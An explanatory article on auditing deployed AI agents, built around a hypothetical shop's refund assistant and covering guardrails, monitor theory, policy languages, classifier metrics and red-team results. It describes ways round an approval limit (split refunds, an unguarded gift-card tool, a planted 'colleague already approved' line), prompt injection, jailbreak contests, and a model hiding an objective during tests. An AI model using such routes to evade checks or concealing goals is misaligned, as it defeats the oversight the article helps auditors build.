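# Auditable guardrails and disclosure of access privileges in deployed AI systems

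## What it means to audit a deployed AI system

An audit of a deployed AI system is a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified person or firm to establish whether a company's statements about the system are accurate, or whether the system meets a standard. Accountants, food inspectors and aviation authorities have long done this kind of work. A deployed AI system is an AI model in use by customers or staff, together with the instructions, tools, credentials, filters and logs around it. Many such systems are now agents, which pursue a task over several steps and act on other software. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, describes an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools for taking actions at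 its discretion. According to the notice, companies can deploy these systems with little or no human oversight.

### The layers of a refund assistant

A hypothetical online shop uses an AI assistant to handle refunds. The assistant has eight layers, and the shop or one of its suppliers can change any of them without changing the others.

| Layer | In the refund assistant | A change that would alter the system |
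|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model, which the shop rents from its developer | The developer substitutes a newer version |
| Instructions | A page of text setting out the refund policy | Someone deletes the line that requires a photo of the damage |
| Loop software | The program that passes text to the model and carries out its requests | The maximum number of steps per email rises from 10 to 100 |
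| Tools | Order lookup, mailbox search, refund payment | A developer adds a tool for changing delivery addresses |
| Credentials | A database login, a mailbox token, a key for the payment service | A login that could only read orders gains the right to edit them |
| Filters | One screen on incoming email, another on the note that accompanies a payment | The shop loosens the first screen after complaints |
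| Human approval | An employee must confirm any refund above 200 euros | The limit goes up to 500 |
| Logs | A record of each request, approval and payment | The shop keeps them for a week instead of a year |

Engineers often call the software around the model the harness, or scaffold. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) links the harness's growing importance to the shift from systems that write a single reply to agents that plan, use external memory and act across several programs.

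Suppose a customer emails a shop at two in the morning to say that her kettle arrived cracked and she wants her 64 euros back. The mail server signals that the email has arrived, which starts the loop software without anyone at the shop doing anything. The first filter checks the email for text that looks like an attempt to give the assistant orders, and lets the email through. The loop software then combines the shop's instructions, the email and a description of each tool into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns a tool call, which is a text request in a fixed format for other software to do something, in this case look up the order. The model has no direct connection to the database, so the loop software looks up the order using the shop's login, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model.

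The model's next tool call searches the mailbox for earlier complaints about the same order, and the one after that requests a refund of 64 euros. A few lines of code check that the amount is below 200. The second filter strips personal data from the payment note, the loop software submits the refund with the shop's key, and the payment service sends the money. Every step adds a line to the log. The same code would have held a 640-euro refund for an espresso machine until an employee had looked at the request.

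Anyone auditing this arrangement would want to know what restrains the assistant, what it can access, and what it does without being asked. It is restrained by two filters, an amount limit and an employee's approval. It can access every email in the mailbox (including those unrelated to refunds), every order, and as much of the shop's money as the payment key allows. It starts processing each incoming email without being asked, and completes refunds of up to 200 euros without anyone's approval. These answers have almost nothing to do with the model itself. They also depend on one another, because an approval step restrains very little if the same payment key also works through a route that the step does not cover.

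### One model, many systems

A shop that deploys an AI system probably shares the underlying model with thousands of other firms. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The agents differ in their tools, approval requirements and autonomy, so the index records those features for each agent.

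Audit findings about the model therefore do not carry over to the refund assistant, and findings about the assistant may no longer hold once someone at the shop raises the approval limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the second problem configuration drift. Even if the model stays the same, a new tool, a looser filter threshold or a different safety classifier can materially change the risk, and an audit of the old settings then no longer describes the deployed system.

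Experiments have measured how much a harness changes a model's safety, and the size of the effect varies. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models on 50 requests for help in making chemicals more harmful, first with each model alone and then with the same model inside five harnesses built for scientific work. GPT-5.2 alone gave a harmful answer to 2% of the plainly worded requests at least once in three tries, compared with 72% inside a harness called DrugAgent and 2% inside another, STELLA. GPT-6-Luna's rate hardly changed under plain requests, but an adaptive attack, which rewords each request based on the model's earlier responses, succeeded on 2% of requests against the model alone and on 8% to 30% inside the harnesses. Lee and colleagues do not yet know which parts of a harness cause the change. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a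 safety benchmark for coding agents, reports a similar result: attacks on the model Qwen3.8-Max succeeded much less often under one harness than under another, although the model was about equally competent in both.

The main evidence on the other side comes from a much larger study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which ran 60,112 scored evaluations of six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, with and without three common scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds barely changed the pooled safety score. The third, which splits a task among several model calls, lowered it by 7.3 percentage points, largely because the splitting dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions. That looks more like a fault in the measurement than a change in the model. But individual models varied widely around these averages. On the same flattery questions, under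 the same scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse than without it and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better.

Both studies recommend testing each configuration, which matters most to an auditor because a shop runs one configuration, not an average of many. Both measured answers, not actions such as payments or deletions. The effect of credentials hardly needs an experiment, since an assistant whose database login can only read orders cannot use that login to alter them, whichever model it runs on. *Trustworthy agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, likewise argues that an overly permissive tool or a badly configured harness can undermine a well-trained model. Anthropic sells models and benefits from an argument that shares responsibility with whoever configures the rest of the system, but the experiments support it.

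*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count by Rismani and colleagues in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. The paper compares this with aerospace, where a stricter rule requires auditors to take evidence from the same level as the fault, so a fault of the whole system calls for a test of the whole system.

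### Claims that an auditor can check

A claim is a statement about the system, a criterion is the standard for judging that claim, and evidence is what the auditor examines to judge it. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the international standard for auditing how organisations run themselves, treats criteria as a set of requirements, which may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policy. Evidence must be relevant to the criteria and verifiable.

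"Our assistant is safe" fails at the first step because it does not specify which harm, to whom, or over what period. The shop could reconcile it with almost any finding. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) uses the term "verifiable claims" only for statements precise enough that evidence could disprove them, and criticizes AI developers' claims as often too vague to assess.

An auditor can test the claim "the assistant pays no refund above 200 euros without a named person's approval" by obtaining the payment service's list of refunds, picking out those above 200 euros and looking for an earlier approval with a name on it. One refund without such an approval refutes the claim. The wording still leaves some questions, such as whether two payments of 150 euros on one order count as a refund of 300, but the shop and the auditor can settle these before anyone opens the records.

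Even a precise claim may be impossible to verify. "The model has no hidden objective" is fairly precise, but Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no amount of outside testing can establish it. A model that concealed such an objective during the tests would leave the same record as a model that never had one. They call a claim "fragile" when an independent party cannot reproducibly check it, or when the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. They consider outside tests adequate for showing that a capability is present or for putting bounds on bias.

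The refund claim also asserts an absence, but the auditor can check it for the past by going through the complete list of payments. To assess whether it will hold next month, the auditor has to examine the mechanism that holds large refunds back and whether anyone can switch it off.

### Four words for checking

People in the field use "evaluation", "verification", "assessment" and "audit" loosely, but Brundage and colleagues distinguish them. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises the properties of an AI system or of the organisation behind it. For example, someone could evaluate the refund assistant by sending it a thousand made-up emails and counting how often it breaks the shop's policy. This requires no claim from the shop. Verification checks whether a specific claim or property is true, as in the comparison of payments with approvals. Assessment covers both. An audit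 is an assessment in which a qualified party works systematically from evidence to provide assurance, which is justified confidence that the stated information is accurate or that the system meets the standard. Assurance comes in degrees, and a careful audit report gives the degree along with the conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues wrote these definitions for companies that train the most capable models or substantially extend them, and excluded firms that only deploy other people's systems. The vocabulary still fits the shop fairly well. They also say that an audit of a downstream firm is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. This seems right for the claim that the assistant treats all customers alike, since the behaviour comes largely from the model. It is too strict for the 200-euro limit. If ordinary code enforces the limit, and the assistant can neither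 alter that code nor pay by another route, then the limit holds whatever the model outputs.

### Who does the checking

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines itself or hires someone to do so on its behalf, as when the shop's finance team reviews last quarter's refunds. In a second-party audit, the auditor is someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer. The shop might audit the firm that built the assistant, or the payment service might audit the shop. Independent bodies, such as certification firms and government agencies, carry out third-party audits.

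These categories obscure the case of an outside firm that the audited company chooses and pays. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing agents, gives this arrangement a separate grade, above review by a second team in the same company and below review by a true third party such as a regulator. The protocol also scores the quality of the evidence, and the lowest score sets the grade of the whole audit. An audit by a fully independent auditor therefore receives the lowest grade if it relies on the agent's own account of its actions. The protocol allows AI tools to gather evidence at any grade but requires a named human to issue the opinion.

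Legal provisions on AI rely on self-assessment more often than on independent assessment. Of the 136 provisions examined in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party.

Auditors outside the company also tend to get less evidence. *AgentLens* (2026), a method for security audits of agents before release, assumes a trusted auditor, typically in-house, who can read the source code, prompts, tool definitions and permission settings and can run the agent in a test environment. An outside auditor may have none of this access. When nobody outside the company can inspect an assistant's private configuration, *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) recommends that the auditor not claim verification and instead list the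 evidence that would be needed. Test scores do not replace this evidence. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) points out that a benchmark measures behaviour on selected tasks, while someone deciding whether to connect an agent to a payment service needs a record of its tools, credentials and approvals.

### Whether a guardrail exists, runs and works

The 200-euro rule is a guardrail, a mechanism that blocks, changes or holds an action according to a stated rule. "The shop has an approval limit" can mean several things, and auditors of ordinary computer systems have long distinguished between them. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), which US federal agencies use for security and privacy, directs assessors to determine whether a control is correctly implemented, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. An auditor of an AI system can ask, more simply, whether the guardrail exists,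 runs and works.

An auditor can show that the approval limit exists by finding the comparison with 200 in the code or settings. This doesn't show that the check ran last Tuesday, because a programmer may have switched it off during a busy sale, or it may be in a version of the software that the shop never used. To show that the check runs, the auditor needs evidence from the live system, such as logs of large refunds being held for approval. Brundage and colleagues list walkthroughs among the things a company can open to its auditors. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one piece of work from start to finish, much like the kettle email. Attestation, a signed statement by hardware or a platform that identifies the code that ran, can add technical proof.

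A guardrail may run and still not work. For example, the employee who approves large refunds may confirm four hundred of them in an afternoon without opening any. The log would contain a named approval for each refund, and the claim as worded would be true. A year without violations also proves little if hardly anyone asked for more than the 200-euro limit that year. Someone has to try to get past the limit to learn whether it works.

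Even a guardrail that works as specified may enforce the wrong rule. Engineers therefore distinguish verification from validation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes verification as building the system right and validation as building the right system. For example, a fraudster who files fifty false claims of 190 euros each never triggers the approval step. The shop loses 9,500 euros even though the guardrail does exactly what its rule requires.

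## Guardrails, and how to state one so that it can be checked

In the technical sense, a guardrail is a written rule together with the software or person that applies it to an input, output or action. The refund assistant's two filters and its 200-euro limit are examples. An auditor needs both parts, because nobody can check whether a rule is applied correctly if the shop never wrote it down.

Governments use the word "guardrail" more loosely. The Australian Government's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) contains ten "guardrails" for organisations that develop or deploy AI, and the government proposed ten mandatory ones for high-risk uses at the same time. Abbott (2024) reported in *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* that the mandatory ones included testing models, keeping humans in the loop and letting people challenge automated decisions. All of these are duties of an organisation,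 and a shop could take on every one without installing anything that stops a payment. The voluntary list is not meant to create new legal obligations, according to the same government's *The legal landscape for AI in Australia*.

A usage policy, such as a page telling staff not to use the assistant for personal purchases, becomes a guardrail only when something enforces it. A model's trained tendency to refuse restrains the model, but nobody can read the rule or find the moment when the model applied it. The tendency also varies with the software around the model, as it did when GPT-5.2 was given the same chemistry requests inside different harnesses. A database login that can only read orders may restrain the assistant better than any filter, but it checks nothing, because it lacks the right to edit orders.

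The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which introduces a report on AI guardrails, questions whether the guardrail metaphor is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific and detailed ways to control risk. Safety engineers usually start from a particular harm, such as the shop paying a fraudster. They work back to the events that could lead to it, assign a control to each event, and plan for the control's failure. The metaphor leaves out most of this work, because a roadside barrier stands still and every car meets it in the same way.

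### Four kinds of guardrail

A fixed rule on tool calls compares the name and arguments of a call with a condition before the call goes out. The 200-euro check receives the refund request, order number and amount, but not the photo of the cracked kettle. The same call always gets the same result, which makes the rule easy to audit, but any mistake in the condition is repeated every time. If the checking software crashes, payments either stop or go through unchecked, depending on how it was built. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system of such rules for agents, points out that rules on tool calls don't prevent attacks that work through the text an agent writes. One of the system's two installation modes also misses tools built into the agent.

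A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories, such as "ordinary email" and "attack". It usually checks text before the main model reads it or before a customer reads the reply. Its errors are hard to notice because an attack it misses leaves the same log entry as an ordinary email, and a customer whose email it wrongly blocks may never find out why nobody answered. Shi and colleagues tested three classifiers that detect prompt injection, which is text planted in an email or web page that a model mistakes for instructions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted attacks, all three missed many attacks and flagged a lot of harmless text.

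A second language model can act as a judge of a proposed action, for example by checking whether a reply promises something that the refund policy rules out. It receives whatever text the software passes to it, and it adds a delay if it has to answer before the action goes ahead. It can assess meaning, which a fixed rule cannot, but an email that misled the first model may also mislead the judge. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another rule system for agents, reduces this risk by asking the judge a yes-or-no question about specific values, but still describes the result as best-effort. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a version in which the agent's own model re-examines its plan, which seems to be the least independent arrangement.

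Human approval holds an action while a person looks at whatever the approval screen shows. Someone has to decide in advance how long the action waits if nobody answers. Approval gives no protection if an employee approves without looking, and experiments can easily miss this. In the Progent tests, no attack succeeded when a person reviewed every set of permissions, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never grant unrestricted payments.

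### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

These guardrails all watch a system as it runs and step in. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what this kind of watching can achieve. He considered any mechanism that observes a program's steps one at a time and halts the program when the next step would break a policy. A run of the program is a sequence of steps, and P(σ) means that the run σ is acceptable. A policy that such a monitor can enforce must meet three conditions:

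1. It judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
2. Later steps cannot repair a violation. If P(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
3. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps. If P(σ) is false, then P is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some number i.

The second condition follows because the monitor cannot predict what the program will do next. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a bad run continue on the chance that later steps will make it acceptable.

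Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". The 200-euro rule is one because a single step breaks it, a payment above 200 euros without prior approval, and nothing that happens afterwards undoes the violation.

"Every customer with a valid claim gets her money" is not a safety property, because however long she has waited, the next step could still be her refund. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but the seller can simply stop. Adding a deadline, say 14 days, turns the promise into a safety property, but a monitor still cannot enforce it, because it can halt a program and cannot halt the clock. (A mechanism that may also add steps of its own can do somewhat more. The shop could set a timer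 that hands unanswered claims to an employee on day 13.)

"No reply reveals anything from another customer's emails" fails the first condition. Whether a reply leaks information depends partly on what it would have been if those other emails had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as Schneider's example that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. In the shop, that rule would stop the assistant from answering anyone after searching the mailbox. "The assistant treats all customers alike" fails for the same reason. An auditor can investigate it by sending pairs of emails that differ only in the customer's name, but no monitor of single runs can guarantee it.

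Safety properties also don't require an assistant to be useful. An assistant that never pays anyone satisfies the 200-euro rule. Tiffany and colleagues accept this limit for Sapien. If a planted instruction causes the agent to stop working, the agent makes no forbidden call, so Sapien does not intervene.

### Rule languages for agents

If programmers write a rule like the refund limit into the shop's ordinary code, an auditor has to read the code to find it. Several languages let people write such rules separately, in a form that both people and programs can read.

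A rule in AgentSpec has a trigger, a condition to check and an action to enforce. In AgentSpec's main example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the action is to ask the user. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a prepared step or make the model reconsider.

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec caught over 90% of unsafe code. By their own counts, its rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs (79%) that a coding agent tried to run after receiving risky instructions. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the fault in question. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless. In tests with a household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a condition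 took less than 3 milliseconds, excluding any wait for a person, while a typical run of the coding agent took about 25 seconds.

The researchers wrote these rules by hand from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the results show that the language can express the right rules, but are weaker evidence that an organization would think of them in advance. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code. One of o1's rules for the robot banned pouring any liquid, which also ruled out watering the plants.

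Progent starts from a stricter default and blocks every tool call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gets more information about the task. Progent automatically adopts a proposed replacement P′ for the current rules P if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, because P′ then permits nothing new. Any other change needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be satisfied, makes the comparison, so the wording of an email cannot cause a wider set of permissions to be classified as a narrower one.

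Progent cut the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents did their proper tasks about as well as without it. The approval step did not contribute to these reductions because, to imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had it accept every request. With the first set of rules left unchanged, the AgentDojo rate was 2.5%.

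*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, and that planted text could cause an update to loosen them. The solver deals with the second problem as long as someone refuses the bad requests. The first problem remains, and it matters for the refund assistant. Progent can draft rules automatically because it assumes that the user making the request is trustworthy, but the refund assistant takes its requests from strangers' emails. Rules drafted from a customer's email would let her help set the limits on her own refund. The shop therefore needs fixed rules of its own, which Progent also supports.

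Amazon Web Services developed Cedar, a policy language, for ordinary applications to control who may do what to which data. Cedar denies a request unless some policy permits it, and a single matching "forbid" policy overrides any number of permissions. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, proved these properties of the design with Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. In their tests, Cedar made decisions 29 to 81 times faster than two rival languages. It can also compare two sets of policies and produce an example of a request that they treat differently, which would let an auditor see whether an edit gave the assistant new powers. Translating such a question into logic and solving it took 75 milliseconds on average.

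AWS also sells a service that applies Cedar to agents' tool calls, which became generally available in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway outside the agent's code intercepts each tool call and checks it against the policies. The gateway turns the tool's name into the action under review and passes the arguments, such as the $450 refund amount in AWS's example, as data. A rule written in a formal language can still be the wrong rule. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds must be "$500 or less" but writes the condition as an amount below 500, which would block a refund of exactly $500.

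### The 200-euro rule and three ways around it

In AgentSpec's format, the shop's rule has a trigger (the assistant is about to pay a refund), a condition (the amount is above 200 euros) and an action (ask a person):

```
rule @hold_large_refund
trigger refund_payment
check amount_above_200
enforce user_inspection
end
```

In AgentSpec, the question in the last step goes to the user, who in the shop has to be an employee, not the customer whose email started the run. Cedar can only allow or refuse a request, so the shop would write one permission for refunds up to 200 euros and another for larger refunds that already have an approval on record.

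Now suppose a customer is owed 540 euros and the assistant pays it as three refunds of 180. Each call passes on its own, so to catch the second one, the monitor must keep a running total for each order. Before each refund, it adds the new amount to that total. If the sum is at most 200, or an approval covers it, the payment goes out and the sum becomes the new total. Otherwise the monitor holds the payment. Here the first refund brings the total to 180 and passes, and the second would bring it to 360, so the monitor holds it. The rule is still a safety property, as Basin (2012) notes of history-dependent access rules in general.

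Cedar stores nothing between decisions. A condition in AgentSpec can refer to earlier steps in the current run, and a policy in Sapien covers a single task. If the customer sends three emails, the assistant makes three separate runs, and each has no record of the others. The shop therefore has to keep the total in its own database and write the rule to read it from there. Rules that depend on history can also refer only to past events. In the language described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a rule may refer to what earlier tools returned but not to the result of the call under review.

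Memory can make rules much tighter. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", a Sapien policy can require the agent to list the transactions first and then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in the list. Tiffany and colleagues checked which attacks their policies would block if an attacker fully controlled the agent. The policies blocked 93% to 95% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. A plain list of permitted tools blocked about half as many. Because these figures assume full attacker control, they are not comparable with Progent's, which count the attacks that fooled a real model.

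These checks depend on what the records contain. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checked recorded agent runs against five general rules, each requiring an approval before some type of risky action. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. In the banking tasks they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs, because the recordings contained no approvals and so the rules flagged every payment. Rules about where a payee's details came from were better at separating attacks from harmless runs, but adding one planted line to the records defeated the simplest version of the check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the details to the lookup that produced them solved the problem. For the shop, this means that an approval has to come from the approval system,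 and an email saying "your colleague Marta has already approved this" must not count.

The assistant could also get around the limit if the shop adds a tool for issuing gift cards. If it sends an unhappy customer a gift card worth 300 euros, the rule doesn't apply, because its trigger covers only refund payments. Schneider describes the same problem with his rule against sending messages, which works only if whoever writes it has found every way of sending one, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the program. Neither memory nor judgement can replace a complete list of the tools that can transfer value, which the shop must update whenever it adds a tool. Cedar and Progent make this easier, because they block a new tool until somebody writes a rule that permits it.

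"Do not mislead the customer" is hard to check for another reason. Sending a misleading message is a bad event that happens at a definite moment, so the rule has the form of a safety property. But Schneider's monitors need conditions that a program can compute, and nobody has an exact test for whether a sentence misleads. Kekatos and colleagues place rules about the meaning of free text outside what their method can check. The shop can write a separate rule for the part that a monitor can check from a record of earlier events, for instance that no message may announce a refund unless the payment service has confirmed one for the same amount on the same order. A person or a second model must judge the rest. An auditor can then confirm that the judge reviewed every outgoing message and that the software blocked those the judge rejected, but how often the judge is right has to be measured separately.

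### The fields of a checkable statement

An audit needs more than a guardrail's trigger, condition and action, mainly because these don't specify what happens when something breaks. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that if a policy produces an error during a decision, Cedar ignores that policy. Suppose the shop gives the assistant a general permission to pay refunds and adds a policy that forbids amounts above 200 euros. The supplier of the refund tool then renames the field "amount" to "total". The forbidding policy now produces an error, Cedar ignores it, and the general permission allows every refund. If the shop had instead permitted only refunds up to 200 euros, the same error would have left no valid permission, and Cedar would have refused every refund. The two versions behave identically until the field is renamed. Cedar comes with a validator that catches most such errors in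 advance, but using it is optional.

A statement also needs a scope, which specifies the systems and types of transfer that the rule covers, an owner who may change the rule and answers for it, and a version, so that an auditor can match last March's payments with last March's limit. For the refund assistant, the full statement might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the 200-euro rule |
|---|---|
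| Scope | Every transfer of value to a customer by the refund assistant, including gift cards and store credit |
| Trigger | The loop software is about to send a call to any tool on the shop's list of tools that transfer value |
| Condition | The new amount plus everything already paid on the same order exceeds 200.00 euros, and the approval system holds no approval covering that sum |
| Action | Hold the call and show the order and the email to an employee on the refunds team; pay only after that employee approves by name; cancel after three working days without an answer |
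| Behaviour on error | Hold the call if the amount is missing, the order total is unavailable or the check itself fails |
| Owner | The head of customer service, who alone may change the limit or the list of tools |
| Version | Version 4, in force since 2 November 2026; added gift cards |

An auditor can turn almost every row into a test. In a copy of the system, she can request a refund of exactly 200 euros and another of 200.01, split a larger request across three emails, send a call with no amount, and disconnect the order database to see whether the system holds payments.

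## Measuring whether a guardrail works

A single unapproved payment of 200.01 euros shows that the 200-euro limit is broken. The filter that screens incoming email for planted instructions is harder to judge, because it is a classifier and every classifier makes mistakes. An auditor has to measure how often it misses planted instructions and how often it flags harmless email.

### Missed harms and false alarms

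The filter can miss an attack, or it can block a harmless email, such as a customer's refund request. Its recall is the share of attacks it blocks, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless emails it blocks. Its precision is the share of blocked emails that are attacks.

Suppose 10,000 emails arrive in a day and 10 of them are attacks. A filter with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% blocks 9 attacks and about 100 harmless emails, so its precision is about 8%. The supplier may have tested the same filter on 500 attacks and 500 harmless emails, where it made 450 correct blocks and 5 false alarms, a precision of 99%. Both figures are right. If *a* is the share of attacks in the traffic, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

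precision = *ar* / (*ar* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

When attacks are rare, *ar* is tiny and most blocked emails are false alarms. If only one in twelve is an attack, the employee who reviews them will probably start releasing them unread.

Recall and the false-alarm rate carry over from the supplier's test to the shop better than precision does, provided the test emails resemble the shop's. Neither means much alone, since a filter that blocks everything has a recall of 100%. Most classifiers give each text a score and block those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold can raise both the recall and the false-alarm rate. The shop can't work out the recall from its logs, so somebody has to send the filter known attacks to measure it.

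### What a clean test shows

A guardrail that passes every test may still fail sometimes. Let *p* be the chance that it fails on a request picked at random from the traffic. If the tester picks *n* requests independently, the chance that the guardrail passes on all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Since 1 − *p* is never more than e⁻ᵖ, that chance is at most e⁻ᵖⁿ. If *p* is 3/*n* or higher, the chance is at most e⁻³, which is just under 5%. So if the guardrail passes all *n* tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/*n*.

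After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be close to 1 in 1,000, or 10 failures a day at 10,000 requests a day. Lowering the upper bound to one failure a day takes 30,000 tests without a failure. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 16 failures a day.

The tests also have to be independent. Three thousand rewordings of one email are not, because a filter that misses one of them may miss them all. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how unevenly models' errors are distributed by giving 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting coffee mugs in a picture. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When models had to answer all four variants correctly, four times each, the average fell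 to 85.8%.

If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen tries right in only 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because errors cluster on certain questions. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong, and they did not test guardrails. But a shop that uses a second language model to judge replies relies on the same kind of system, and it can learn little from one pass through a test set about whether the judge will reach the same verdict tomorrow.

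The bound doesn't hold against attackers, because they don't pick their emails at random. If a filter misses one attack email in a million, three thousand random tests will almost certainly find no misses. But an attacker who finds one email that gets through can send it every day, and the filter will fail every time. More random testing barely helps. Testers therefore try to break through on purpose, which is called red-teaming. The result describes how far people with certain skills and a certain kind of access got in a given number of hours.

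### How developers test safeguards against misuse

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for evaluating misuse safeguards, the technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model:

1. State the requirement. "Users are not allowed to" do something becomes "safeguards must prevent users from" doing it, along with the attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions.
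2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers out altogether and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, for example from red-teaming, fixed sets of test prompts and automated attacks. Third parties should collect some of it or assess what the developer collected.
4. Plan regular retests, because new attacks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough, and show the reasoning to outsiders.

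The developer sets its own requirement at the start, so an auditor has to judge the requirement as well as the evidence. A shop that promised only to stop "customers without technical skills" from tricking its assistant could pass all five steps and still lose money to professionals. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also provides an example safety case, a structured argument from evidence to a conclusion, for use in the final decision.

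*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed results for one such safeguard from Anthropic, a set of classifiers trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers learn from example conversations that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted topics. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

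Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with prizes of up to $15,000. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a field, and use it to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, as estimated from usage logs. Some extracted harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

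The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it automatically. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Human testers spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, not on the version with these modest increases.

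The human testing also exposed a guardrail failure outside the classifier. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found that the classifier had correctly flagged the text, but the surrounding software had kept sending text for a short while afterwards.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a successor that uses much less compute in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They replaced the separate checks on prompt and reply with a classifier that reads the two together, and then split the work into stages. In the final version, a probe (a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity) scores every exchange with almost no added compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

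The study compared four systems. It defined a serious failure as an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Added computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Red-team attempts | Serious failures | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate checks on prompt and reply | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
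| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version, probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and hard to dispute. The refusal rate is also low, though Cunningham and colleagues compare it mainly with the 0.38% rate from 2025. The final version refuses slightly more often than two of the three other systems in their comparison.

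The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious failure, after 30 hours. If the final version failed as often as the two-classifier version, they would expect 1.7 failures in 198,000 attempts and would see one or none almost half the time. Even at the earlier design's rate, they would see one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence, since one tester may send thousands of variations on a single idea. The forbidden questions and the prize rules also changed between rounds.

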